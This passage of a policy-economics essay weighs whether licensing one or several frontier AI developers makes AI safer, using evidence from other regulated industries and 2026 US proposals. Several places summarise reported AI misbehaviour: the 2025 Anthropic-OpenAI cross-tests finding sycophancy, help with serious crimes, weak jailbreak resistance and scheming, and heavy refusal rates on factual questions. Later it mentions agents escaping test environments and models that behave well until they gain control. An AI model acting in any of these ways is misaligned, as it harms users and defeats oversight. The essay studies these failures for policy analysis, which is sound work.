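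Developers that do different things are hard to compare. A company whose customers are mostly programmers will have different accidents from one that runs a chatbot for teenagers. Shleifer's rule can allow for differences the regulator observes, but Armstrong and Sappington warn that she needs detailed knowledge of them. They also warn that if she adjusts badly, some firms will suffer hardship while others make easy profits. In the scoring example, if shared difficulty had a standard deviation of only 0.5, comparing a developer with a single rival would make the regulator's judgement worse, because it would remove little shared difficulty and add the rival's luck.

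AI test scores may also be getting noisier. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that testing whole systems, or several agents together, introduces many more sources of variation than testing a model.

Grading developers against one another can also discourage them from sharing research. If a new method would raise a developer's own score by 4 points and each rival's by 3, publishing it shrinks the lead it gives the developer from 4 points to 1. Armstrong and Sappington make the same point about cost-saving research that spills over to other firms, because the spillover lowers the price the researching firm may charge. A regulator who grades developers this way would therefore have to give credit for published safety work.

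Comparing firms does not help with safety that the regulator cannot observe at any of them, such as protection against rare catastrophes. Tangerås's result depends on a signal of quality, and without one the regulator would have nothing to compare.

### Developers that test each other

Rival developers can do some of the observing for a regulator. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own internal safety tests on each other's public models, and in August both published the results. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could test the models' own behavior.

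At Anthropic, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, judged that OpenAI's o3 model was often at least as well aligned as Anthropic's best models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. In simulated conversations they were more willing to help with serious crimes, including terrorist attacks, and in most cases a direct request was enough. Every model from either company except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and all of them sometimes endorsed a user's apparent delusions.

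OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models kept to their original instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and gave more false answers. In tests for scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved least.

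The exercise was better at finding faults than at ranking companies. Neither company attempted a precise comparison. For one test, OpenAI replayed attacks that its staff had developed against OpenAI's own models, which probably made Claude look better. Anthropic used one version of Claude to run many of the conversations and another to score them, and it could not use tests that required access to the models' private reasoning. Both companies tested only released models, so they learned nothing about each other's security or unreleased systems.

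A second set of tests can still catch many faults that the first misses. Bowman and colleagues argue that no single team can explore every useful scenario, and OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests in areas outside its own priorities, such as whether a model will report wrongdoing to outsiders. Suppose each company's tests miss 30% of serious faults. If they miss faults independently, two sets together miss 9% and three miss about 3%. If half of the faults each company misses would escape every company's tests, and the rest are missed independently, two sets miss about 18% and three about 15%. A regulator therefore learns more from developers who test in different ways than from a larger number who all test alike.

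Voluntary cross-testing is fragile. *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that shortly after the 2025 tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access and accused OpenAI of using Claude data for competitive purposes, though researchers at both companies wanted joint testing to continue. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies were discussing a new arrangement. The agreement would be legally binding, cover commercially available models and forbid either company to keep the other's data, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). It was not complete at the time.

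Companies that test each other also have a reason to be lenient, because a company that writes a harsh report can expect one in return. A licence could reduce this problem by requiring developers to open their models to rivals, who would send their results directly to the regulator.

A regulator can also learn from staff who change employers. An engineer who has worked at two laboratories can tell whether the second one's precautions are unusually weak, and the regulator can hire people from one developer to inspect another. If only one developer is licensed, anyone there who reports a problem risks losing their job at the only employer in the country that does this work.

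### Who explains the technology to the regulator

A sole licensee may be the state's only source of expertise on frontier models. Its engineers would tell officials which tests are feasible and how long they take, and nobody else would have the experience to contradict them. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* warned in 2023 that concentration in this market could increase regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

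Governments start from a weak position. Clark and Hadfield (2020) pointed out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation's budget was about $6 billion. Both authors had ties to OpenAI when they wrote the paper, and Clark later co-founded Anthropic, so even proposals for independent oversight have come partly from inside the industry.

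Clark and Hadfield propose that governments set safety goals and license private regulators, which developers would pay to oversee them and which would compete for that business. They name capture and collusion as risks. A single developer would make capture more likely because every private regulator would depend on the same customer.

With two developers, the regulator can ask one whether the other's excuses are plausible. The rival has a strong incentive to answer honestly if a strict rule would hurt it less than its competitor. If the rule would cost both of them money, that incentive disappears, and the regulator may hear the same exaggerated cost estimate from each.

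The number of developers also affects how hard they lobby. In the running example, a sole developer would lose 6 a year if the regulator admitted an equal rival, so it would pay up to that amount to prevent it. If there were already five developers, a sixth would cost each of them only 0.4, or 2 in total. Armstrong and Sappington describe a related problem, in which politicians rely on a regulator's advice about whether to admit another firm and the existing firm tries to influence that advice. It can be best for the politicians to favour competition, sometimes admitting a new firm even when the regulator recommends against it.

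Lobbying against a rule that binds every developer benefits the whole industry, so companies free-ride on it as they do on safety research. If a rule would cost the industry 3 a year, a monopolist would spend up to 3 to defeat it. Each of five equal developers would lose only 0.6, so it would spend at most that much and would rather let the others pay. Free-riding therefore protects the public, unless the companies are few enough to agree to split the cost of lobbying.

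The largest American developers are already working together. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in mid-September that OpenAI was working with its two top competitors to address safety problems. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three companies planned a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* adds that Altman supports an industry-wide standards body and a formal process for disclosing serious incidents to the government.

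This is not evidence of capture, and a joint body could spread good methods faster than a regulator would. But companies that agree in advance on what is feasible give the regulator one opinion where she might have had three. She could keep some of the benefit of having several developers by questioning each company separately before the joint body settles on a standard.

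## What happened in other industries where quality was hard to see?

Nobody has compared countries that license one frontier developer with countries that license several. But economists have studied hospitals, vehicle inspectors, rating agencies, banks and nuclear plants, where regulators or customers could see only part of the quality they cared about. More competition was associated with worse hidden quality in some of these industries and with better quality in others. The results seem to depend on who sets the price, how often failures occur and who suffers from them, so these conditions also affect how far each study applies to AI.

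### Hospitals that bargained over prices

In 1991 the British government made hospitals in the tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) compete for contracts from the local authorities that paid for treatment. Hospitals and authorities negotiated over price and quality, but the public had no data on how good each hospital was. The authorities mainly wanted more operations and shorter waits.

Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, compared English hospitals facing different amounts of competition and followed them as government policy changed. They used deaths after a heart attack to measure the quality that buyers could not see. Hospitals in competitive areas cut their waiting times, but more of their heart-attack patients died. Propper and colleagues conclude that these hospitals let unmeasured quality fall to improve the waiting times that buyers watched.

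The timing supports this reading. The working-paper version, *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003), covered 1991 to 1999 and measured competition by the hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. Ministers promoted competition until 1995, played it down for two years and then discouraged it. The gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995. A permanent difference between city and country hospitals would not have changed with the policy. Over the whole period, the extra deaths outweighed the lives saved by better technology, a gain the trade publication Hospital Healthcare put at 7%.

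Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern when measured and unmeasured work are substitutes. Hospitals could skimp on heart-attack care and lose few patients, because ambulances take heart-attack patients to the nearest hospital.

The study's main weakness is that it has only one measure of hidden quality. Hospitals may have moved effort from emergency care to planned operations, where patients' choices responded more to quality. If so, overall quality could have risen even as heart-attack care got worse. Death rates at a single hospital also vary a lot from year to year, and the study had no direct data on what managers did.

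### The same hospitals with fixed prices

The government tried competition again in 2006, with different rules. Patients who needed planned treatment could now choose among several hospitals. The government fixed the price hospitals received, so they could attract patients only by offering better or faster care. A new booking system showed waiting times, and a website later added information on quality.

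*Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) followed 433,325 heart-attack patients from 2002 to 2008 to test whether death rates began to fall faster after mid-2006 in places where patients had more hospitals to choose from. Before the reform, the trends were about the same in places with more and less choice. Afterwards, death rates fell 0.31 percentage points a year faster where competition was one standard deviation higher. The average death rate was 13.8%. Going from two equal hospitals to four would have made the annual fall 0.39 points faster. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the reform prevented about 300 heart-attack deaths a year.

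The paper also tested whether some other feature of cities explained the result. The number of competing secondary schools nearby, which should not affect heart attacks, had no effect. The estimated effect of living in a city was about half as large as the main effect and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The estimates also imply that in places with a single hospital, death rates fell by about 1.0 point a year before the reform and 0.6 after it. In places with an average amount of competition, they fell by 0.9 points a year before the reform and 1.0 after it. Most of the gap therefore opened because progress slowed where there was no competition. That still counts as a benefit of competition if progress would have slowed everywhere without the reform, but nobody can observe whether it would have.

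*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals before and after the same reform. According to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), it found that heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, and that competition did not raise costs.

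Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper's 2010 working paper compares 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007, with a smaller group for heart attacks. A 10% fall in a standard index of market concentration was associated with a 2.46% fall in heart-attack deaths, or about a third of a percentage point. Deaths from all causes also fell, but by less, and patients went home sooner. Hospitals with more rivals had higher death rates than other hospitals before the reform and lower rates afterwards.

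The heart-attack result depends partly on how the researchers adjust for differences between hospitals. Without those adjustments, the estimate for deaths in hospital is less than half as large and could be due to chance, although the other measures of mortality still show an effect. The public-health professor Allyson Pollock and her co-authors argued that Cooper's study did not prove cause and effect, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Government claim that patient choice improves healthcare is based on flawed research*. The comparison of trends before the reform answers part of that criticism, but it cannot rule out another change in 2006 that helped hospitals with many rivals.

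### Why the two reforms had opposite effects

In *Competition, Incentives and the English NHS*, Propper points to fixed prices and better information. In the 1990s, a hospital could win a contract by charging less, and the buyer could not see how much quality it gave up in return. After 2006, prices were fixed, so they no longer affected the choice of hospital. Family doctors, who refer many patients for the same operations, could also steer people away from poor hospitals. Cooper and colleagues compare these doctors to the repeat customers in Klein and Leffler's reputation model.

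Simple arithmetic shows how a fixed price changes the incentive. Suppose a hospital receives a price $p$ for each patient, quality $s$ costs it $c(s)$ per patient, and each extra unit of quality raises its number of patients by a fraction $r$. It improves quality until the extra cost per patient equals the profit from the patients it gains:

$$c'(s)=r\,[\,p-c(s)\,].$$

More competition makes patients more responsive to quality, which raises $r$. If $p$ is 0.5 and $c(s)$ is $s^2/2$, quality rises from 0.41 to 0.62 when $r$ goes from 1 to 2. When firms set their own prices, competition also lowers the profit on each customer, which can cancel or reverse the gain in quality.

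A fixed price helps only if it covers the cost of treating another patient. Suppose treatment costs an additional 0.6 regardless of quality, so that the hospital now loses money on every patient it attracts. If it had been providing good care out of professional pride, a larger $r$ gives it a reason to provide worse care.

Competition may have lowered the quality of joint replacements in English NHS hospitals. *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2020) examined planned operations, which hospitals competed for. After the 2006 reform, emergency readmissions following hip replacement rose by 0.57 percentage points more at a hospital with an average number of rivals than at one with none, compared with a pre-reform rate of 5.72%. For knee replacement, the corresponding gap was 0.30 points, compared with a pre-reform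 rate of 1.9%. Competition had no effect on heart bypass surgery. Moscelli and colleagues roughly estimate that hospitals lost more money on joint replacements than on bypasses, which would explain the different results.

They too found that the reform reduced deaths from heart attacks, and they also found that it reduced deaths from hip fractures. Hospitals may have diverted effort from planned operations to emergencies, the reverse of what may have happened in the 1990s. But readmissions are an imperfect measure. Hospitals with more rivals also sent joint-replacement patients home sooner, which could have caused some of the readmissions, and patients who change hospitals may be sicker in ways the records don't show.

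American evidence also suggests that the profit margin matters. Medicare pays hospitals fixed prices, and Cooper and colleagues report that most studies of it found that competition improved quality. Gowrisankaran and Town found that competition reduced quality in California, which they attributed to Medicare paying hospitals there too little for heart-attack treatment.

The two English reforms differed in both prices and information, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of each. The joint-replacement result makes it unlikely that a fixed price is enough by itself. Heart-attack deaths may also be a poor guide to a hospital's overall quality, because Moscelli and colleagues found little correlation between the quality of a hospital's emergency care and that of its planned care.

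### Inspectors whom motorists can choose

Vehicle emissions tests protect the public, but the motorist pays for the test and wants to pass. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests by more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. New garages seemed to use leniency to win business.

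The researchers inferred leniency from pass rates, after allowing for differences between the cars, and did not observe cheating directly. Garages with many neighbours may still attract cars that are cleaner in ways the data don't capture. But the loss of customers after a failed test is direct evidence of the pressure on inspectors. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2002) had found the same pressure in California, where motorists were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

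New York limited what garages could charge for inspections, so they had little room to compete on price and competed on leniency instead, which motorists want and the public doesn't. When price competition between English hospitals was restricted, they competed on heart-attack survival or waiting times, which patients care about. A fixed price therefore protects the public only if customers care about the same quality that the public does.

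Auditors can become more honest without a change in their number. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment alone contributed.

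### A third credit-rating agency

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The borrower usually pays for the rating, although investors rely on it. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, grew through mergers and won more customers.

*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which Fitch grew at different rates between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Where Fitch gained more of the market, the two older agencies, Moody's and S&P, gave higher ratings. Their ratings also matched the interest rates investors demanded less closely and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. This may be because an agency with less future profit to protect takes less care over its reputation or, more simply, because borrowers shop around for a good rating.

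Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have changed anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) allowed for unobserved differences between industries and found no evidence that competition inflated ratings. The original result is now disputed, at least for ordinary corporate bonds.

Who pays a new competitor may matter more than its arrival. Xia (2014) studied what happened when Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, began rating companies that Standard & Poor's already rated. Standard & Poor's ratings of those companies improved, becoming more responsive to changes in credit risk. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so the improvement may have had other causes, but competition from an agency that earned nothing by pleasing borrowers seems to have made Standard & Poor's more careful.

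Garages and rating agencies certify the quality of other people's cars and bonds, so they resemble the organisations that audit AI developers more than the developers themselves. A hypothetical example shows why competition between auditors could be harmful. Suppose ten developers, each worth the same to an auditor, are divided equally among the licensed auditors. An auditor that passes an unsafe developer has a one in five chance of being found out and losing all its clients. If it fails the developer instead, it has a one in two chance of losing that client to another auditor, provided there is one.

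A sole auditor loses nothing by being honest. With two auditors, each has five clients and loses one client on average by issuing a false pass, but only half a client by being honest, so both stay honest. With five auditors, each has two clients and loses 0.4 of a client on average by issuing a false pass. That is less than the half a client lost by being honest, so auditors have a reason to lie.

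If the regulator assigns the auditors, an auditor loses no business by honestly failing a developer, so the temptation to be lenient disappears however many auditors there are. The regulator can then license several auditors and benefit from the different faults they find. In the voluntary arrangements of late 2026, developers still chose their evaluators.

### Banks that lost their protection

American banks once earned dependable profits because state and federal rules restricted who could compete with them. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) examines whether losing this protection made banks take more risks. It covers large American bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, when states relaxed their rules on branches and new kinds of competitors appeared.

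One study measured a bank's market power by comparing its stock market value with the value of its assets in its accounts, since a bank with valuable future profits is worth more than its assets. Banks that scored higher held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which means that depositors with their own money at stake considered these banks safer. This supports the theory that a licence worth keeping makes its holder careful.

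The main problem is that a high market value can also reflect good management. Well-run banks would then be safer and more valuable even if market power had no effect. Keeley partly addressed this by showing that market values were lower where states had relaxed their branching rules.

Later findings are mixed. Jayaratne and Strahan (1998) found that banks' loan losses fell after American states allowed them to open branches statewide, probably in part because better banks took business from worse ones. Boyd, De Nicoló and Jalal (2006) found that banks in more concentrated markets were closer to failure, both among about 2,500 small rural American banks and in a separate sample from 134 countries. Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina (2013) found that results for Spanish banks depended on how competition was measured. Market concentration had a curved relationship with risk, as in Martinez-Miera and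 Repullo's model, while results using a direct measure of pricing power in lending supported Keeley.

Two studies suggest that competition can make a firm both riskier and easier to inspect. Jiang, Levine and Lin followed American banks as states removed barriers to competition from banks elsewhere. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (2017) found that stronger competition made banks considerably riskier. *Competition and Bank Opacity* (2016) found that it also led banks to manipulate their accounts less and correct them less often. A regulator might accept some added risk in exchange for better accounts, if she can act on what she learns from them.

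### Nuclear plants with new owners

Around 2000, American electric utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent producers. The utilities could generally recover their costs from customers, while the new owners sold power at market prices and earned nothing from a reactor that wasn't running. Opponents feared the new owners would skimp on safety.

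*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at nuclear reactors that were sold with changes at reactors that were not. The safety measures included fires, unplanned events that could lead to an accident, and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and some measures improved, even though the sold reactors produced more electricity.

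A likely reason is that many faults in a reactor also stop it from producing. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $960,000 in revenue each day it is shut down. An owner who repairs equipment to avoid this loss also removes some causes of accidents. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, reliability and this part of safety are complements.

The study provides little evidence about the number of firms. The sales changed who owned the reactors and how the owners earned money, but not how many reactors there were. Ownership became more concentrated. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) reported that three companies had come to control about a third of American nuclear capacity, and that the reactors' performance had improved by about 10%. Buyers may also have picked reactors that were easy to improve.

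The data also could not show whether the risk of a disaster had changed. Suppose the buyers ran 50 reactors for ten years, and each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe core damage every year. The chance of no such accident would be 95%. If the sales had doubled the risk, the chance of no accident would still be 90%. Hausman could study only less serious events, which are useful for judging the risk of a disaster as long as they have the same causes.

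Nuclear regulators also have powers that AI regulators lack. The American regulator stations its own inspectors permanently at each plant. In 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) recounts that the industry's own inspection body had been criticising the plant's management for years. The regulator could act because other power stations kept supplying electricity, which supports the argument that a regulator can more credibly threaten to withdraw a licence when another supplier exists.

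### The industries compared

| Industry | What was visible | What was hidden | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals, 1990s | Price, waiting times | Heart-attack survival | Rivals competed for negotiated contracts | Shorter waits, more deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Waiting times, some data on quality | Much of clinical quality | Patients chose among hospitals with fixed prices | Fewer heart-attack deaths, but more readmissions after hip and knee operations |
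| Vehicle inspection | Pass or fail | Whether the test was honest | More garages nearby, with limits on price | More passes |
| Credit ratings | The rating | Care taken over it | A third large agency | Higher and less accurate ratings, though later work disputes this |
| Banks | Accounts, interest on uninsured deposits | Risk of the loans | Fewer barriers to competition | Riskier banks in some studies, safer ones in others |
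| Nuclear plants | Shutdowns, lesser faults | Chance of a disaster | New owners without regulated prices | Visible safety no worse, and better on some measures |

### What carries over to AI

AI developers set their own prices, so their market is more like the hospital market of the 1990s than the one after 2006. Customers also compare capabilities and speed, much as health authorities compared waiting times. The 1990s result is therefore the more relevant warning for safety work that customers cannot see. A government could not easily copy the later switch to fixed prices, because models differ too much for an official price list. If it did fix prices, developers would compete harder on whatever customers noticed, probably capability.

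Competition looks more promising for failures that harm customers often. The hospital data covered roughly 60,000 heart attack patients a year, about one in seven of whom died, so a few years of records were enough to compare hospitals. AI models leak documents and give wrong medical answers in comparable numbers. A regulator who published reliable figures on these failures could expect customers to respond, provided each extra customer was profitable for the developer, counting any future business they may bring.

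Catastrophes are different because no records show who is careful. The bank and nuclear studies come closest to this situation, and both had to use substitutes for such records. Keeley used interest rates on uninsured deposits, which reflect how risky a bank looks to depositors who would lose money if they were wrong. Insurance premiums might similarly indicate an AI developer's risk if a licence required cover, though insurers would have little experience on which to base them.

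Hausman's measures suggest a different substitute, counting smaller incidents. An AI agent breaking out of its test environment may be comparable to an unplanned event at a reactor. Such counts would be most useful for faults that also make the product worse, since a developer then has a commercial reason to fix them. They would miss a model that behaves well until it gains control of something dangerous. A developer could also lower its count by hiding incidents, so the counts are of little use without inspectors on site.

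The most important difference between these industries may be who bears the harm. Competition sometimes improved hospital care, where patients themselves suffer if the care is bad. But it made emissions inspections more lenient for motorists, who do not suffer noticeably from their own exhaust. A customer who wants an AI model to refuse fewer requests is in a similar position to the motorist, so licensing more developers could weaken safeguards unless every licence sets a minimum standard for them.

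We cannot tell from these studies whether two developers would be safer than five. Cooper and colleagues measured competition by the logarithm of the number of equal hospitals, which assumes that going from one to two has the same effect as going from two to four, so they did not test the race models' prediction that the second competitor matters most. A local market with one hospital was also never a true monopoly, since patients could travel and the government could compare the hospital with more than a hundred others. A country with a single frontier developer would have neither safeguard unless it could rely on developers abroad.

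## How do actual and proposed licensing regimes affect the number of AI developers?

As of the end of 2026, none of the main American proposals for regulating frontier AI sets the number of developers. They would still affect that number by determining which companies count as frontier developers, what it costs to be one, and who can stop a release. The Trump administration already influences releases under rules it has not published.

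### Counting the developers

Many companies sell language models, but far fewer train their own, and fewer still are at the frontier. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner calls the frontier a moving benchmark because it consists of models that match or exceed the best available. He says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, but that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also develop frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts "roughly five frontier labs".

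By May 2026, five companies had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, test their models before release. *Washington just became AI's pre-deployment regulator* (stephenvantran, 2026) lists them as Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Way of counting | Number |
|---|---|
| American developers with a clear lead | 3 |
| Companies with federal testing agreements in May 2026 | 5 |
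| Signatories of the White House Accord in September | 6 |
| Companies in the AI Safety Index, including foreign ones | 9 |

Adding Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Moonshot to the nine companies in the index gives 13. Whether licensing five developers would mean closing existing companies or admitting new ones therefore depends on which count the regulator uses.

The number of developers a legal definition covers can also change over time. The July text of a House bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 1.5 × 10¹⁸ useful operations in that time, reaching the threshold costs about $130 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the cost falls to about $33 million after four years, and companies well behind the frontier will exceed the threshold. A definition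 relative to the frontier would exclude them, but no company could be sure in advance whether it was covered.

### Is there room for more than one?

The higher training costs are relative to the size of the market, the more they push frontier AI towards natural monopoly. In the Cournot version of the running example, each of $n$ developers earns $48/(n+1)^2$ a year before training costs, so a monopolist earns 12. The market can support five developers if training costs each of them 1 a year, three if it costs 3, and only one if it costs 6. Rising training costs don't reduce the number of developers as long as the market grows equally fast.

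So far, rising costs have not left a single developer in the lead, and companies are still releasing new models. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, unveiled Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, in December. Running a model also costs money, because every answer uses computing power. That part of a developer's cost grows with its number of customers, so it gives a large company no advantage.

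This evidence does not settle the matter, because several firms can exist in a market that one could serve more cheaply. If training costs each developer 1 unit a year, five developers spend 5 units, while a monopolist would spend 1. Investors may also be covering losses in the hope that their company will be the only one left. In that case, the number of developers will fall later even if the government does nothing, and a regulator who licensed five could end up with two.

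### American practice in 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models. It allowed developers to give the government confidential access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, which is longer than an entire product cycle, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. The order ruled out using the scheme to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

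Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) calls this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. According to the Center for American Progress, the controls forced both models out of public access.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit the release, which Altman called "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

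In early August the administration reportedly completed the framework that the order had called for. It had not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear even which models the framework covered. ARI, which advocates federal AI rules, says the administration regularly blocks frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria.

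The administration says participation is voluntary. Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation and prefers commitments from the companies, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. In *United States*, a law firm's summary, Tam also describes the federal approach as mostly voluntary and led by industry, with a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations. The text of the order supports this account, as does OpenAI's description of the limited launch as a request.

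But OpenAI received that request two weeks after the government had restricted a competitor's products. Conner sees the export controls as an implicit threat to every later model, and concludes that the administration has built a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. He cannot show why OpenAI agreed, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, a company that has just seen the government restrict a rival's products would probably treat a request as a condition of release.

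This practice applies to models rather than companies, so it does not limit the number of developers, but it may still discourage newcomers. A company planning its first frontier model cannot read the rules it will have to meet, while an established developer can ask officials what they want.

### The proposals before Congress

Three bills would give federal oversight of frontier AI a legal basis. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation regime and give the government power to block dangerous models. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a more far-reaching system of company charters, and Anthropic has also made proposals.

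| Proposal | Who or what it covers | What needs approval | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Advanced AI models | Every release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, draft (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Frontier models, including those used only inside the company | No licence, but models must meet federal standards | Government evaluators inside the companies |
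| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Trahan) | Frontier developers | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verification organisations |
| National AI Charter Act, framework (Representative Jayapal) | "AI companies", not defined | The company itself, and any high-risk system | A new charter authority, with government testing |
| Amodei's outline of 30 November | The most advanced models | No general licence, but the government could block unsafe models | Independent testers and embedded evaluators |

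As their sponsors and the press describe them, none of these proposals would cap the number of developers. Only Jayapal's would license companies. Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime, but for models, so any company whose model qualifies could enter. Hashim and colleagues say the act would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act would not require developers to hold a licence, yet Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. CAISI would test models before a company uses them internally, and could require developers to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties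 and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

The FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure. Its July version requires all frontier developers to publish a report on each new model and adds duties for "large" and "very large" developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The revision would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

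Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim's (2026) *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop. Six weeks later, Amodei published an outline that went much further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he now wanted risk assessments before training and government power to block unsafe models. He also suggested that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a better one.

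If better models speed up research, a leading company's advantage can grow with each generation. A waiting period would slow that growth and could keep more companies close to the frontier. In the race models, however, small leads encourage developers to cut corners.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would halt advanced AI development until regulators had set safety requirements, temporarily reducing the number of permitted developers to zero. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that the bill would also permanently ban superintelligence and let the government break up companies that violated the law, which could turn one developer into several.

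All of this may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that they will push for frontier safety legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain, because a Republican will still be president.

### Jayapal's charter and the structure of the industry

Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed framework, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), the system is modelled on the oversight of national banks. A company able to train a frontier model would almost certainly be worth more than $1 billion, so Congress would in practice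 decide the number of frontier developers by approving or rejecting each one. Established developers would have a strong incentive to lobby against new applicants.

The framework's ownership rules could affect the number of developers more. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and a chartered AI company could not be in search, social media or retail. Taken literally, these rules would prevent Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, in their present form, from holding a charter. Of the large American developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic come close to qualifying.

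If the other six turned their AI divisions into independent companies, the number of developers would stay the same, but each new company would lose the parent that pays for its computers. If they closed or sold those divisions, the number could fall to two or three. Much would depend on how Congress defined "AI company", because the framework doesn't define it.

Charters would come up for renewal every ten years, so a developer that cut safety at a random moment would wait five years on average for the next renewal decision. In the running example with a one in five chance of detection, a penalty delayed that long deterred developers only if there were at most two. Executives would also certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, so the framework does not rely on renewal alone.

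### How rules change the number without fixing it

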